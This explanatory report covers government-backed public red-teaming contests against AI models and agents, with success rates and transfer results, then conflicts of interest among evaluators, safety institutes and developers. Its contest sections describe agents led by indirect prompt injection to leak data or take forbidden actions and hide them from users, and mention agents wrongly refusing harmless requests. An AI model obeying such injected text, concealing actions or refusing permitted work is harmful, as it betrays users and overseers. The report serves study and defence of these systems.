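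## Public red-teaming challenges run with governments

In a public red-teaming challenge, almost anyone can volunteer to compete, usually for prizes, to make AI models break their rules or give harmful answers. Governments took an interest early. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) counts eight mentions of red teaming in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

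Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit in New York that wants to build a community of AI evaluators, has run challenges with White House support, with NIST and with the government of Singapore. The company Gray Swan runs contests on its website, the Arena, with support from UK AISI and later from CAISI.

### How a challenge works

The organiser usually writes the tasks, and its partners help choose which harms the tasks cover. At the DEF CON hackers' conference in 2023, the organisers matched their tasks to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists one task in which the participant played an employee who had to persuade a model to grant administrator rights on a company's computers.

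The organiser also recruits the participants, sometimes through other institutions. Six people from Japan took part in Singapore's 2024 challenge, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). They came from universities, Japan's AI Safety Institute and other research bodies.

A technology company normally provides the platform, as Scale AI did for DEF CON. Developers connect their models to it, and the organiser may hide the models' names so that participants don't pick a company they want to embarrass.

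Judges then decide which attacks worked. Gray Swan uses AI judges, which respond immediately, and lets participants appeal to a human. Government experts heard those appeals in its 2025 challenge. In Singapore, human annotators assessed the conversations.

Developers and governments often pay for the prizes. After the challenge, organisers send the successful attacks to the developers so that they can fix the weaknesses. Organisers also write a public report, sometimes with government staff as co-authors, but tend to withhold most of the successful attacks from the public.

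### DEF CON, August 2023

Humane Intelligence organised the DEF CON challenge with SeedAI, another nonprofit, and AI Village, the group that hosts AI events at the conference. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy supported it. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people took part. They tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each participant had 50 minutes to try 21 tasks, and the winners received an Nvidia graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*.

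Participants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today reported these success rates from the organisers' findings:

- 76% for getting a model to produce faulty mathematics
- 61% for geographic misinformation
- 45% for legal misinformation

Participants found it much harder to make the models break their own rules.

Participants sent about 61 messages for every attempt they submitted, and they presumably submitted the ones they thought had worked. The 76% rate for bad arithmetic therefore partly measures how well people could recognise a success, and it doesn't mean that the models got three-quarters of sums wrong. Ordinary users can also run into bad arithmetic by accident.

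*What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports that Humane Intelligence's researchers called public red teaming no substitute for other measures. It also notes that the challenge covered only text models.

AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* said that single examples of bad behaviour can show testers where to look but aren't a proper evaluation. The group therefore asked participants at DEF CON in 2024 to write reports on flaws using UK AISI's Inspect framework. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the new round as "less flashy and more procedural".

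*To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, that year. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme decided which reports justified a change to the model's documentation and a cash reward. This process produced better evidence than a single bad answer would, but it let the developer judge complaints about its own model. AI Village had arranged for independent experts to help settle disputes.

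### NIST's exercises in 2024

NIST worked with Humane Intelligence on two linked events under its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The first was an online qualifier in September and October 2024, open to any adult living in the United States. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 people enrolled and attacked three language models. Each model played a different role:

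- A meal planner, which participants tried to push into giving harmful food advice.
- A travel adviser, which they tried to make state false facts or plan nonsensical trips.
- A film and television guide, which they tried to make reveal spoilers.

Revealing a spoiler is harmless, so telling a model to keep one secret is a safe way to test whether it follows a rule under pressure. But a model that withholds a film's ending might still reveal sensitive information, so evaluators also need to test it with realistic secrets.

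The second event took place at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security, in Arlington, Virginia, that October. Four organisations submitted AI models or office software for testing. The organisers drew the red teamers from the 30 best performers in the qualifier and split them into two teams. The teams attacked the systems and assessed whether NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI was useful for red-teaming. Kennedy and colleagues describe the design of both events but don't give the number of attempts or a success rate for either.

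#### The missing report

About 40 participants at CAMLIS found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST never released the results, as one participant confirmed in a short September 2025 post, *unofficial publication* (2025). The participants had written a report on the weaknesses and how they exploited them, and it was due around January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office. "Draw your own conclusions", the participant added. Wired had published a story about the exercise in August 2025.

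There is strong evidence that the report stayed unpublished, but weaker evidence about why. The timing fits The Decoder's account of political pressure, but it doesn't rule out a more ordinary cause, such as a company's objection or worries about releasing working attacks. NIST could have addressed worries about the attacks by leaving out the details. The Decoder also pointed out that new federal guidelines called for the same kind of testing that NIST had not publicized, so the new administration wasn't opposed to red teaming itself.

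Kennedy and colleagues, several of them from Humane Intelligence, described the CAMLIS event at the same conference a year later, but identified their partner only as an "undisclosed" part of the US government. NIST also published some of ARIA's other work. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications, and NIST staff combined red teaming with ordinary model tests and user trials. NIST released that report on 13 November 2025 and a planning manual for similar evaluations on 18 September 2026, although CAISI stopped publishing its own reports that year.

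The public therefore knows how NIST tested and what it learned in the pilot, but not where the office software at CAMLIS failed. Companies that use NIST's risk guide also never saw what the red teamers thought of it. Humane Intelligence recruited the red teamers and helped run the event, but its involvement didn't make the findings public.

### Singapore's multilingual challenge

Most AI safety tests are in English, although people use the same models in many other languages. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency responsible for digital industries, ran a challenge with Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024 to look for cultural bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* argues that no single organisation could test across so many languages and cultures.

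More than 350 people from nine Asian countries took part in the challenge, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). They worked in English and regional languages, some in Singapore and others online, and tested four models: AI Singapore's SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Cohere's Aya and Meta's Llama 3.1.

Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reported that the participant needed only one prompt in 86.1% of the bias incidents. A user who asks one ordinary question could get the same biased answer without trying to trick the model.

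The 70% figure is harder to interpret because it is the share of biased answers that came up in regional languages, which depends on how much of the testing people did in those languages. If participants held 70% of their conversations in regional languages, the models would have been equally biased in English. To compare languages, a reader needs the number of biased answers per attempt in each one.

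IMDA ran another challenge in 2026, with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. The subject changed from bias in models to leaks of private data from finished applications, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that safeguards were weaker in regional languages than in English. The 2026 round attracted far fewer people, but it tested products closer to those the public uses.

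### The agent challenge of 2025

UK AISI supported a much larger contest on Gray Swan's Arena from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The targets were AI agents with simulated tools for tasks such as looking up medical records or buying goods. Participants had to make the agents break their instructions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) sorts the 44 scenarios into four groups: leaking confidential information, adopting a harmful goal, producing forbidden content and taking forbidden actions.

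Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight developers, including some that the developers hadn't released yet. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. (The paper's abstract rounds this down to "over 60,000".)

UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind paid for the $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how it divided the money:

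| Prize | Amount |
|---|---|
| Places on leaderboards for breaking the most scenarios | $86,000 |
| A share for each successful attack | $45,000 |
| First person to break every scenario in a wave on one model | $25,800 |
| Finding harmless requests that agents wrongly refuse | $10,000 |
| Newcomers' first successful attack | $5,000 |

The ten participants with the most successes could also go straight to job interviews at Gray Swan or UK AISI. UK AISI was a sponsor, a judge and a possible employer, and its staff later co-wrote the paper. US AISI officially joined as a second judge on 2 April, according to Gray Swan (2025), four days before the contest closed.

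#### What the success rate means

About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million). Zou and colleagues prefer to measure the share of user sessions that ended in a success, which averaged 12.7%. That share was 5.7% when people attacked the agent directly in conversation, but 27.1% for indirect attacks, which hide instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a file.

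They also report a 100% success rate, which means that at least one attack worked against each model in each target scenario, not that every attack worked.

None of these figures gives the risk from one determined attacker. The 3.4% is an average over beginners and experts, weak and strong models, and easy and hard scenarios. A real attacker can pick the weakest target, reuse an attack that worked before and keep trying. If each attempt had the same chance p of working, and the attempts didn't affect one another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

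1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 3.4% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 30% after 10 attempts, 50% after 20 and 97% after 100. Participants averaged about 900 attempts each, so a patient person could easily make 100.

The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts affect one another. A skilled attacker learns from each failure and does better than the formula predicts, while an unskilled one might repeat the same bad idea 100 times without success.

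Zou and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attacks more directly. They ran 4,700 of the best attacks from the contest on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in it. With one query, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. By 10 queries, most models broke them in close to 100%.

This is much stronger evidence about a determined attacker than the 3.4%, though it assumes the attacker already has a collection of proven attacks. It also leaves out defences around the agent, such as blocking an account after a long run of suspicious requests, or limiting the agent's tools so that a successful attack does little damage.

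### Later rounds with UK AISI and CAISI

A later Gray Swan contest focused on indirect attacks and made success harder. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates overstate a typical attacker's chance of success in one attempt, because participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

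CAISI's role had changed since 2025, when its predecessor helped to judge. This time, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI advised on how to analyse the results and received data from the contest. It planned to use the data to improve its own security tests.

The two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, received all the data, while each participating developer received only the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights. The institutes can therefore compare how different companies' models fail, which no single developer can do from its own share. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models.

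The round also produced better evidence on how attacks transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One family of near-identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single attack may therefore work on all of a company's agents, even if they run on different models.

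In February 2026, the newsletter *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) reported that Gray Swan had launched a challenge on indirect attacks, with $40,000 in prizes from UK AISI and five developers. This was apparently a new round, although the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed had a prize pool of the same size. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan launched a $300,000 challenge with "leading AI labs", according to an announcement in its *Latest News* that mentions no government partner.

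### Who takes part, and what the prizes reward

Participants are self-selected. They need free time, an interest in attacking AI and usually good English, so they aren't representative of the public or of professional criminals. A few very skilled people also account for a large share of the successful attacks, as Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge.

An unrepresentative crowd can work very well for a developer that wants to find weaknesses, because one clever person is enough to find each flaw, but it is a serious problem for a government that wants to estimate how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a public exercise is still better than relying on a developer's own team, which may be too uniform and may define harm to suit the company. Their case is strongest for the Singapore challenge, where participants from nine countries could recognise insults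 and stereotypes that an American team might miss.

Prizes influence what participants look for. In the 2025 challenge, a second successful attack by the same person on the same model and scenario earned no extra points. Breaking many scenarios once therefore earned more points than studying one weakness in depth, and participants had good reason to start with easy targets and stop once an attack worked. The contest also banned automated tools, which a real attacker could use to make thousands of attempts with little effort.

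Gray Swan tried to correct for some of this. It paid for wrongly refused requests, which would otherwise have earned nothing, and gave newcomers their own prizes. In the later round it gave the models random names, listed them in a different order for each person and started each person on a different model. Most models then attracted 130 to 160 attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of people attacking a model and how often attacks on it succeeded, so uneven attention probably doesn't explain the large gap between the best and worst models.

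### Sponsors whose models are in the contest

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for a challenge that tested their own models. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest. Its *Test Safety at Scale* advertises the Arena to developers as a way to test models before release, and the company counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its users. An organiser that needs repeat business might avoid testing for harms that would embarrass a customer, or describe bad results gently.

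The later paper shows how close the relationship is. Seventeen of its co-authors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, which all had models in the contest, and five worked for UK AISI or CAISI.

To limit conflicts of interest in 2025, Gray Swan had government experts check the AI judges' decisions and rule on appeals, and it hid the models' names from participants. It also promised not to train its own defence products on the attacks. Government judges make it harder to favour a sponsor, but UK AISI had paid for some of the prizes and, like Gray Swan, wanted the contest to succeed.

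The published results are stronger evidence than these assurances. Gray Swan reported that every sponsor's models had failed. Anthropic and Amazon both helped design the scenarios for the later contest. Anthropic's model came first, but 51% of the attacks in the rerun succeeded against one of Amazon's models, the second-worst result. The sponsors evidently didn't buy good scores, but they could still have influenced which scenarios were used, and outsiders can't check that from the scores.

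### Comparing one challenge with another

The challenges have produced percentages that look alike but measure different things:

| Challenge | Participants | Systems | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 8 models | 45% to 76% for three types of misinformation | Share of submitted attempts |
| NIST at CAMLIS, 2024 | About 40 | From 4 organisations | 139 ways past safeguards | A count, with no rate |
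| Singapore, 2024 | Over 350 | 4 models | 86.1% needed one prompt | Share of the bias incidents found |
| Agent challenge, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 models | 3.4% | Share of all attempts |
| | | | 12.7% | Share of user sessions |
| Indirect attacks, published 2026 | 464 | 13 models | 3.2% | Share of all attempts |
| | | | 12.8% | Share of attempts submitted for judging |

The two Gray Swan contests had almost the same success rate per attempt, 3.4% and 3.2%, but these rates don't show whether agents became safer in between. The second contest used different models and scenarios, allowed only indirect attacks, and usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user.

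Even within one contest, conditions differed between models. In the later round, three models couldn't process images, so they weren't tested on the scenarios that required them. Most models ran with their reasoning mode off, but some, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last, ran with it on.

Gray Swan's main reply is that fixed tests are worse. A speaker from the company argued in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that a standard benchmark doesn't adapt to new defences, so a good score can give "a false sense of security". CAISI similarly argues for contests because real attackers keep changing their methods. Dziemian and colleagues hope to hold a new round every quarter with fresh scenarios and the latest models. This would keep the results current but make each round harder to compare with the one before.

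Rerunning the same attacks on newer models partly avoids this problem. When Dziemian and colleagues did so, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This is a fairer comparison than success rates from two contests because the attacks were the same. However, developers receive the attacks from a contest and can train new models to resist them. A lower success rate may therefore mean only that a developer has fixed the known attacks, and people would have to invent new ones to find out whether the model is safer.

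## Staff who move between evaluators, institutes and developers

Many people who join an evaluator or an institute come from developers. They may still own shares in the company, have friends who work there and hope to go back. Less commonly, a red-teaming contest can lead to a job interview at UK AISI.

### Routes from one employer to another

The routes differ mainly in who pays and whether there is a job to return to:

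| Route | Who usually pays | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hire | The new employer | No agreed end date |
| Fixed term | The new employer | The person has to find another job or a new contract |
| Secondment | The old employer, the new one or both | The person goes back to the old employer |
| Fellowship | Often a charity or university | The fellow stays on or looks for work |
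| Advisory post | The institute, often for part-time work | The adviser may have kept another job throughout |
| Assignment under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The home organisation, the government or both | The person normally goes back to the home organisation |

Someone on secondment knows they have a job to return to, so they keep a stronger tie to their old employer than someone who resigned. Staff on fixed-term contracts have to look for work before their term ends, perhaps while testing the models of the companies most likely to hire them.

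The Trump administration's Tech Force brings early-career technologists into federal agencies for two years, along with a few managers from private companies. About 60 people had started work when FedScoop published *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. The programme's leader, Kevin Hennecken, also wants federal staff to spend time at companies and then return, and suggested trying this at NASA. If CAISI did the same, its testers would learn a lot about how developers work, then return to test their recent colleagues' products.

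People can also work for a second organisation without leaving the first. Ryan Greenblatt worked under contract on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident while on the staff of Redwood Research, according to the copy of METR's report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR also lists him among its technical staff.

### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

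The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. The two organisations negotiate the split, and a nonprofit may pay all, some or none of its employee's salary.

If METR qualified under the Act, it could lend CAISI a researcher on this basis. CAISI would gain a specialist it might struggle to afford, and the researcher would keep their job at METR. But federal conflict-of-interest law also covers borrowed staff, so the researcher normally couldn't help CAISI decide whether to give METR a contract.

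The Act became controversial because of its use in the White House, not at US AISI. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* described how Jason Matheny, then a White House adviser, used the Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Matheny had been CSET's founding director, and he now runs RAND.

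The complaint is based on funding ties. CSET depended almost entirely on the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China while he was in the White House, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that such arrangements let AI companies influence policy "from the inside".

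Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Congress passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts.

The documents support Buchanan on the important question of who paid him. Georgetown paid his salary and benefits, but the government reimbursed it every month, so CSET's donors weren't ultimately paying a White House official. Anthropic didn't exist until 2021, so nobody can have made the earliest grants with the company in mind. Buchanan did have a real tie, because a job was waiting for him at a centre with one dominant donor. But he and Anthropic could both have favoured export limits for their own reasons, and the Examiner acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

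### Into and out of the US institute

Most of the publicly known moves at US AISI and CAISI involve senior staff:

| Date | Person | Move |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Elizabeth Kelly | From the White House to US AISI, as its first director |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano | From the Alignment Research Center to US AISI, as head of AI safety |
| February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | Leaves US AISI; later works for Anthropic |
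| April 2026 | Collin Burns | Formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic; chosen to direct CAISI and removed within days |
| April 2026 | Chris Fall | Former Energy Department official; becomes CAISI's director |
| July 2026 | Chris Fall | Resigns |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | Joins the board of OpenAI's foundation |

#### Kelly and the departures of 2025

Elizabeth Kelly had advised President Biden on economic policy and worked on his executive order on AI, TIME reported when she took charge of US AISI. She oversaw the institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and left in February 2025, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025). She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's speaker biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*.

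An official who makes an agreement with a company and later works for it invites suspicion. There is no public evidence that Kelly was discussing a job with Anthropic while her institute was negotiating with it, though it would matter a great deal if she was. US AISI also announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, which makes special treatment for Anthropic less likely.

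Others at the institute had reason to look for work that month, because the new administration was planning cuts and most staff were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss. Fortune (2025) warned that the layoffs might "prove fatal" to the institute. It survived, but the threat of layoffs can lead testers to leave for jobs at developers even if nobody is fired.

#### Christiano's appointment in 2024

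Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR, a leading nonprofit evaluator. By 2024 he was about to join a government institute.

VentureBeat reported before his appointment that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They feared that his association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, would damage the institute's objectivity. They had similar worries about longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. One source also complained that managers had rushed his hiring.

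The report relied on at least two anonymous sources, so it is good evidence that some staff were angry but weak evidence of how many. They objected mainly to his beliefs. They seem to have worried that he would steer NIST's work towards hypothetical catastrophes, not that he would go easy on OpenAI, his former employer.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Biden's executive order had asked NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". He also thought a quick hire deserved celebration, given the order's tight deadlines, but he understood why scientists who were used to careful measurement were uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks. In its official statement on the appointments, quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, the government said it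 had picked people who were "the best in their fields".

#### The removal of Collin Burns

Accounts of Burns's removal differ on whether he had started the job, who removed him and why. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Washington Post, whose anonymous sources said Burns began work at CAISI on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials were reportedly concerned that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

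The Commerce Department gave a milder account, which Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The department said it had selected Burns but chose Fall instead while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". An official thanked Burns and explained only that the department had "decided to move in a different direction". Mitchell's article first said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction withdrew that claim.

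MeriTalk repeated the Post's report that Burns had been asked to resign, and counted him as a CAISI director who had resigned. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also says that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. SAN was probably repeating the Post too, so neither article adds much to the Post's evidence.

The two versions are partly compatible, because a new employee may spend the first few days on onboarding. The disagreement about the reason is more serious. The Post's explanation is more specific and fits the timing, but it comes from unnamed people. The department gave its explanation on the record, but it had an obvious reason to avoid admitting a vetting mistake.

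If the Post's sources were right, officials may have worried less about lenient testing than about Anthropic's quarrel with the government. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had called the company a supply chain risk. Burns could have dealt with an ordinary conflict of interest by staying out of decisions about Anthropic, but that would have left CAISI's director with no say in tests of one of the most important developers.

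Nimitz Tech's *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026) also described the episode as a sign that the government struggles to recruit technical talent. A researcher thinking of leaving Anthropic for CAISI would notice what had happened to Burns.

#### Fall's resignation and Christiano's new post

Fall had no comparable history at an AI company, but he served only three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that his appointment had always been temporary, though in April the department had announced him simply as "the next Director". NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

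On 9 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Christiano was joining the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. He also joined its safety and security committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the company's board as well, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a non-voting observer there.

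It is unclear whether Christiano has left CAISI. Axios described his work there in the past tense, while the foundation called him a current senior technical adviser and said he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He would have little need to recuse himself if he had left. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) wrongly described him as a former head of the agency.

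Recusal from OpenAI's models alone would leave part of the conflict in place, because a test of a rival's model could also affect OpenAI's business. But the broader recusal keeps one of CAISI's most experienced evaluators away from the center's main work.

Financial News reported criticism that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation. The OpenAI Foundation argued that Christiano had been an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were good enough. He could be more critical than other candidates for the board, but the public cannot see what he says in its meetings.

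### UK AISI's staff

Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the institute. Jade Leung also joined with experience at a developer. The press has paid much less attention to where UK AISI's staff go when they leave than to departures from CAISI.

In 2025, UK AISI's job advertisements offered technical staff £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including a "technical talent allowance" on top of normal civil service pay. The allowance helps UK AISI recruit specialists, but a leading developer can pay a senior researcher several times as much. UK AISI's testers, whatever their previous jobs, therefore have a financial reason to stay on good terms with companies that might hire them.

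The agreement the British and American institutes signed in 2024 promised "expert talent transfers", according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The announcement did not name any staff or give the number or length of postings. A posting between the two governments would create fewer commercial conflicts than a job at a developer. Postings for classified work could still be hard to arrange, because visitors would need the host government's permission to see its secrets.

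### Rules on conflicts of interest

#### American law

Under section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a federal official commits a crime by taking part in a matter that would affect their financial interests. The law also covers the interests of the official's spouse and minor children, any organisation where the official is a director or employee, and anyone the official is negotiating with about a job. It would apply to Christiano if he is still at CAISI, because the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

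An official with a conflict of interest can stay out of the matter, known as recusal, or sell the investment that causes the conflict. A government ethics office can issue a "certificate of divestiture", which lets many officials delay the capital gains tax on the sale if they move the money into approved investments.

Shares in a private company can be hard to sell. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. She wrote that OpenAI let her sell her shares only at certain times and wouldn't let her donate them. In 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of the proceeds. The pledge greatly reduced what she could gain from OpenAI's success, but it left her with some financial interest until she could sell.

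For a year after leaving a company, a federal official should normally stay out of matters that directly involve it if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. This applies even if the official owns no shares in the company. The agency can make an exception if it needs the official's expertise.

A former official can never represent a company to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they played a substantial part while in government. The rules for former officials generally don't forbid taking a job at the company. Kelly could therefore work for Anthropic, but she normally couldn't represent it to the government on the testing agreement she had overseen.

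#### British rules on later jobs

Britain's Business Appointment Rules can restrict what civil servants do for up to two years after they leave. People whose new job might create a conflict of interest have to apply for permission first. The department decides for most staff, and it can approve the job, require a delay or set conditions. A common condition is a ban on lobbying the government. Former officials must also keep protecting confidential information.

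The main concerns are that a company might have rewarded an official for a favourable decision or might exploit what the official knows. A tester moving from UK AISI to a developer could raise both. Breaking the UK rules is not a crime, which makes them weaker than the American ones in an important respect.

#### The evaluators' own policies

No comparable law covers METR's staff when they assess a company. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest "where possible" and to disclose in its reports any that remain. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test METR uses, in which staff write down the full details of a conflict, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

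This is a sensible test, but METR's own staff have to guess what an outsider would think. People who share an office and many friends with AI researchers may find those ties more normal than an outsider would.

Apollo Research has a firmer and clearer rule on its employees' conflicts. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer. But Apollo itself has more of a conflict than METR, because it generally expects the organisations it works for to pay a market price, while METR refuses developers' money.

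The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written minimum conditions for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. Its checklist includes a question on whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company under test or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that someone who left the company the week before, or who is considering a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months.

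Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his recent job at OpenAI. Cunningham had written publicly about the move, but the checklist asked only about current jobs, so a reader who relied on the checklist wouldn't have learned of it.

### One career under these rules

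A hypothetical researcher, Ruth, leaves Anthropic to work at CAISI for two years and keeps her Anthropic shares. She can't test Anthropic's models until she sells the shares. She probably shouldn't test its competitors' models either if the results could affect Anthropic's value.

After eight months she can sell for the first time. She does so and reinvests the money in approved funds, but she should normally still avoid Anthropic's tests until a year after she left. CAISI can authorise her to start sooner if it urgently needs her knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards. In her second year she helps to test an Anthropic model.

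Four months before her term ends, Ruth begins talking to METR about a job. She now has to stay out of any CAISI decision that would affect METR's finances, such as a contract. If she were talking to OpenAI instead, she would have to stop working on tests of OpenAI's models. CAISI can manage these conflicts only if it knows about the talks, so she needs to tell its ethics staff early.

At UK AISI, Ruth might also have needed permission to move to METR. The British government funds METR, so if she had helped award that money, the department would have had good reason to delay her move or keep her away from METR's dealings with the institute.

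A hypothetical employee left Anthropic two and a half years ago, joined METR six months ago, and owns no Anthropic shares. METR is now planning to assess a new Anthropic model. On the AEF-1 checklist, she can truthfully answer that she doesn't work for Anthropic. Under a 48-month rule like PNAS's, she would have to declare her old job. The result of METR's reasonable-outsider test might depend on whether she helped build the safeguards METR will assess, and on whether her closest friends still work on them.

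Ruth also knows secrets from both earlier jobs. METR (2026) tells staff to base comments about developers only on public information, and limits details of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved. She therefore couldn't support a conclusion with a confidential result from CAISI. But she can't forget where the earlier model was weak, and might choose better tests because of it. METR would have to decide whether using her experience this way was fair to Anthropic and CAISI, and financial disclosure wouldn't help with that.

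Anthropic might offer a former employee her old job back while she is working on an assessment. If she worked at CAISI and wanted to consider the offer, she would have to stop work on the assessment. At METR, she and her managers would have to apply METR's own policy.

### The criticism of METR's ties

METR attracted much more scrutiny in September 2026. It had just investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had named METR as an example of the embedded evaluators he wanted developers to let in. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

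Curi gave two examples. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident was married to Christiano, who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

METR answered that it took no money from the leading developers and that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. Others in the industry said that AI research had always been a small, close-knit field and that people from the developers were well suited to judging what models can do.

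The answer about dates is accurate but incomplete. METR published its findings in late August, about two weeks before OpenAI announced the appointment. Choosing a board member often takes longer than that, so Christiano may already have been in talks with OpenAI during the investigation. Under US ethics rules, a federal investigator whose spouse was seeking such a post would have had to consider stepping aside. METR isn't bound by those rules, but it could have removed much of the doubt by saying when the talks began and whether the investigator knew about them.

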